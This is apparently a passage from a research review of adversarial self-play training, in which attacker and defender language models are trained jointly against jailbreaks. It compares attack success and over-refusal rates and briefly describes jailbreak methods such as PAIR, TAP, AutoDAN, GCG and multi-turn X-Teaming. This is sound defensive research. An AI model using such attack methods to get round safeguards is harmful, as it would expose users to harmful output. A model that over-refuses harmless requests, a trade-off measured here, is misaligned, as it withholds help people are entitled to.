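| Before training | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
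| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Adapting attacker (full MAGIC) | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

Here, training against the frozen attacker led to a lower attack success rate (12.7%) than training against the adapting one (19.8%). But training against the adapting attacker produced a more useful model, which refused fewer harmless requests and gave better general answers.

Suppose disguised harmful and disguised harmless requests are equally common and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The defender trained with a frozen attacker makes a mistake on (12.7 + 8.4)/2 = 10.6% of requests, and the one trained with an adapting attacker on (19.8 + 3.2)/2 = 11.5%. By this measure, the two defenders are about equally good, and adaptation mainly changed how cautious the model was. The defender trained with an adapting attacker does better in the other two columns.

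The row without an attacker shows a gap in coverage. This defender trained on plain harmful requests but no disguised ones. It learned to resist disguised attacks, but also refused half of the disguised harmless requests. It still answered nearly all harmless requests that merely contained alarming words.

Starting with a stronger attacker did not make the defender safer by this measure either. When Wen and colleagues skipped the attacker's initial training on rewriting strategies, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time, the lowest rate in the comparison. However, the defender answered only 87.6% of disguised harmless requests.

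### What an adapting attacker adds to the data

Joint training collects data on the current defender facing attacks that the attacker has found to work. This data approximates the defender's half of unilateral coverage without requiring knowledge of the most robust policy in advance. The quality of the approximation depends on how well the attacker searches.

Liu and colleagues measured how varied the attacks were. They trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another through self-play. A language model then classified about 250 prompts from each attacker using a published list of 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while the self-play attacker used its most common tactic in 29.8%.

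They summarise such shares by an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the shares in bits. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, H would be 2 and the effective number would be 4. The effective number was 1.9 with a frozen defender and 4.6 with self-play.

An attacker that has found one weakness gains little by looking for others until the defender fixes it. A log of outputs from an attacker trained against one model version can therefore be large but have very little coverage. Self-play broadens the log, but with 4.6 effective tactics out of 35, there are still many that the defender rarely or never faces. Wen and colleagues also warn that their attacker's exploration depends strongly on its initial training.

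A further experiment could test whether the benefit of joint training comes from the data it produces or from the attacker adapting to the defender. Researchers would save every prompt from a joint training run, with its label, and train a new defender on this fixed log, using the same number of samples and the same computing time. If the new defender were just as robust, a fixed dataset with good enough coverage could replace the adapting attacker. If it were less robust, the defender would also need records of its own mistakes as they change during training, which a log made with another model cannot supply.

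### Attacks that adapt to the finished defender

Tests with prompts written in advance have the weakness of any fixed log, so all three teams also ran attacks that respond to the defender. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise a prompt after seeing the reply. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by selection and mutation. GCG uses the defender's internal calculations to search for strings of text, which are often unreadable. For the Qwen2.5 7B model, success rates before and after training were as follows, in per cent:

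| Attack | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5 → 18.5 | 45.0 → 7.2 | 44.4 → 25.3 |
| TAP | not reported | 48.8 → 10.0 | 63.8 → 35.6 |
| AutoDAN | 55.5 → 33.6 | not reported | 47.8 → 24.4 |
| GCG | not reported | 61.6 → 25.3 | 43.9 → 11.3 |

Joint training clearly helped against attacks it did not include. AdvGame improved least against GCG, which fits its focus on readable attacks. But adaptive attacks still caused many more failures than plain requests. MAGIC's defender failed on 13.4% of plain harmful requests from HarmBench and on 35.6% when TAP rewrote them. AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger relative of AutoDAN, succeeded 54.7% of the time.

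These tests compare jointly trained defenders with the original models and with other defences. They do not include the same defenders trained on fixed prompts or against a frozen attacker, so they cannot show how much of the robustness comes from adaptation during training.

Conversations with several turns were harder to defend. Self-RedTeam's game ends after one prompt and one reply, so its defenders never trained on the later states of a conversation. Liu and colleagues tested them on 50 harmful requests with X-Teaming, which spreads each request over several turns. The number of requests for which an attack succeeded fell from 44 to 40 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 38 to 33 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Only the smallest model improved a lot, from 44 to 31.

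For MAGIC, Wen and colleagues extended the game to several turns by instructing the attacker to take earlier replies into account. The corresponding attack success rate, which counts a harmful request as a success if any of ten attack strategies works, fell from 94.9% to 85.4%. When every attempt is counted separately, the rate fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

### Does joint training reach a safe equilibrium?

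Both Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues motivate joint training with a theorem that a defender at equilibrium gives only safe replies. The proof by Liu and colleagues relies on refusal as a fallback that never scores below 0. For practical safety, several further conditions have to hold:

- Training has to reach an equilibrium, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, the theorem does not guarantee.
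- The attacker must be free to send any prompt. If training restricts it to rewriting certain requests, the guarantee covers only the attacks it could have produced.
- The judge must be right. A reply that is harmful but scores well counts as safe.

The training rewards also depart from the theorem. Self-RedTeam adds rewards for following a format and for preserving the meaning of the original request, and these are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as constraints on the two players and argue that the theorem still applies. But the proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, and one of the constraints rules out that defender by forbidding refusals of harmless requests. The argument can be repaired if some permitted defender refuses every harmful prompt and gives a safe answer to every harmless one.

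Wen and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that an ordinary Nash equilibrium only limits the defender's average score on each prompt. Suppose refusing is the best possible reply to some prompts and scores 0, so that the value of the game is 0. On another prompt, 90% of the defender's answers are good and score 1, while 10% are harmful and score −1. The average there is 0.8, so an attacker who wants the lowest score sends a different prompt, and the defender can keep giving harmful answers to this one at equilibrium.

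Their own theorem uses a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the best possible reply to every prompt, including those the equilibrium attacker never sends. Every reply is then safe if some reply to each prompt scores at least 0. MAGIC's rewards meet this condition if the judge works properly. A refusal earns 1 for being harmless and loses at most 0.5 for being unnecessary, so it scores at least 0.5. A harmful reply loses 1 and gains at most 0.5, so it scores −0.5 or less.

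The remaining condition, that the defender always gives the best reply, does not hold in the experiments. On WildJailbreak, 19.8% of attacks on MAGIC's Qwen2.5 7B defender succeeded, according to the same classifier that judged replies during training. At the equilibrium in the theorem, the rate would be zero. The defender may be close to an equilibrium against the attackers that its training can produce, but the theorem would then not cover other attacks.

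Wen and colleagues base their claim that the game reaches an equilibrium on a different test. They paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 harmful requests and found that progress eventually levelled off. This could happen because the game reached an equilibrium or because the attacker got stuck. Liu and colleagues similarly cite a harmlessness rate near 100% during training, which measures the defender only against its own training partner and the plain requests.

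AdvGame has no comparable safety theorem. Paulus and colleagues show that their game, which penalises both models for departing from reference models, has a unique equilibrium if each model can choose its replies to each prompt independently. As in other penalised games, every reply that the reference model might give still has some probability, so the trained model would give a few harmful replies even at the exact equilibrium.

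AdvGame's defender is also more vulnerable to some other attacks than to AdvGame's own trained attacker. With ten prompts per request, the trained attacker succeeded against the Llama defender 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.8% for TAP and 24.4% for GCG. The numbers of attempts differ, and GCG has access to the defender's internals. But TAP, like AdvGame's attacker, writes readable prompts, so unreadable text doesn't fully explain the difference.

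A stronger test would freeze the defender and train several new attackers against it from different starting points, each for a long time, as in the Go example. If any attacker succeeds, the defender is not at a safe equilibrium. If all of them fail, that is good evidence that the defender can withstand attackers of that kind, though it does not rule out an attack that none of them found.
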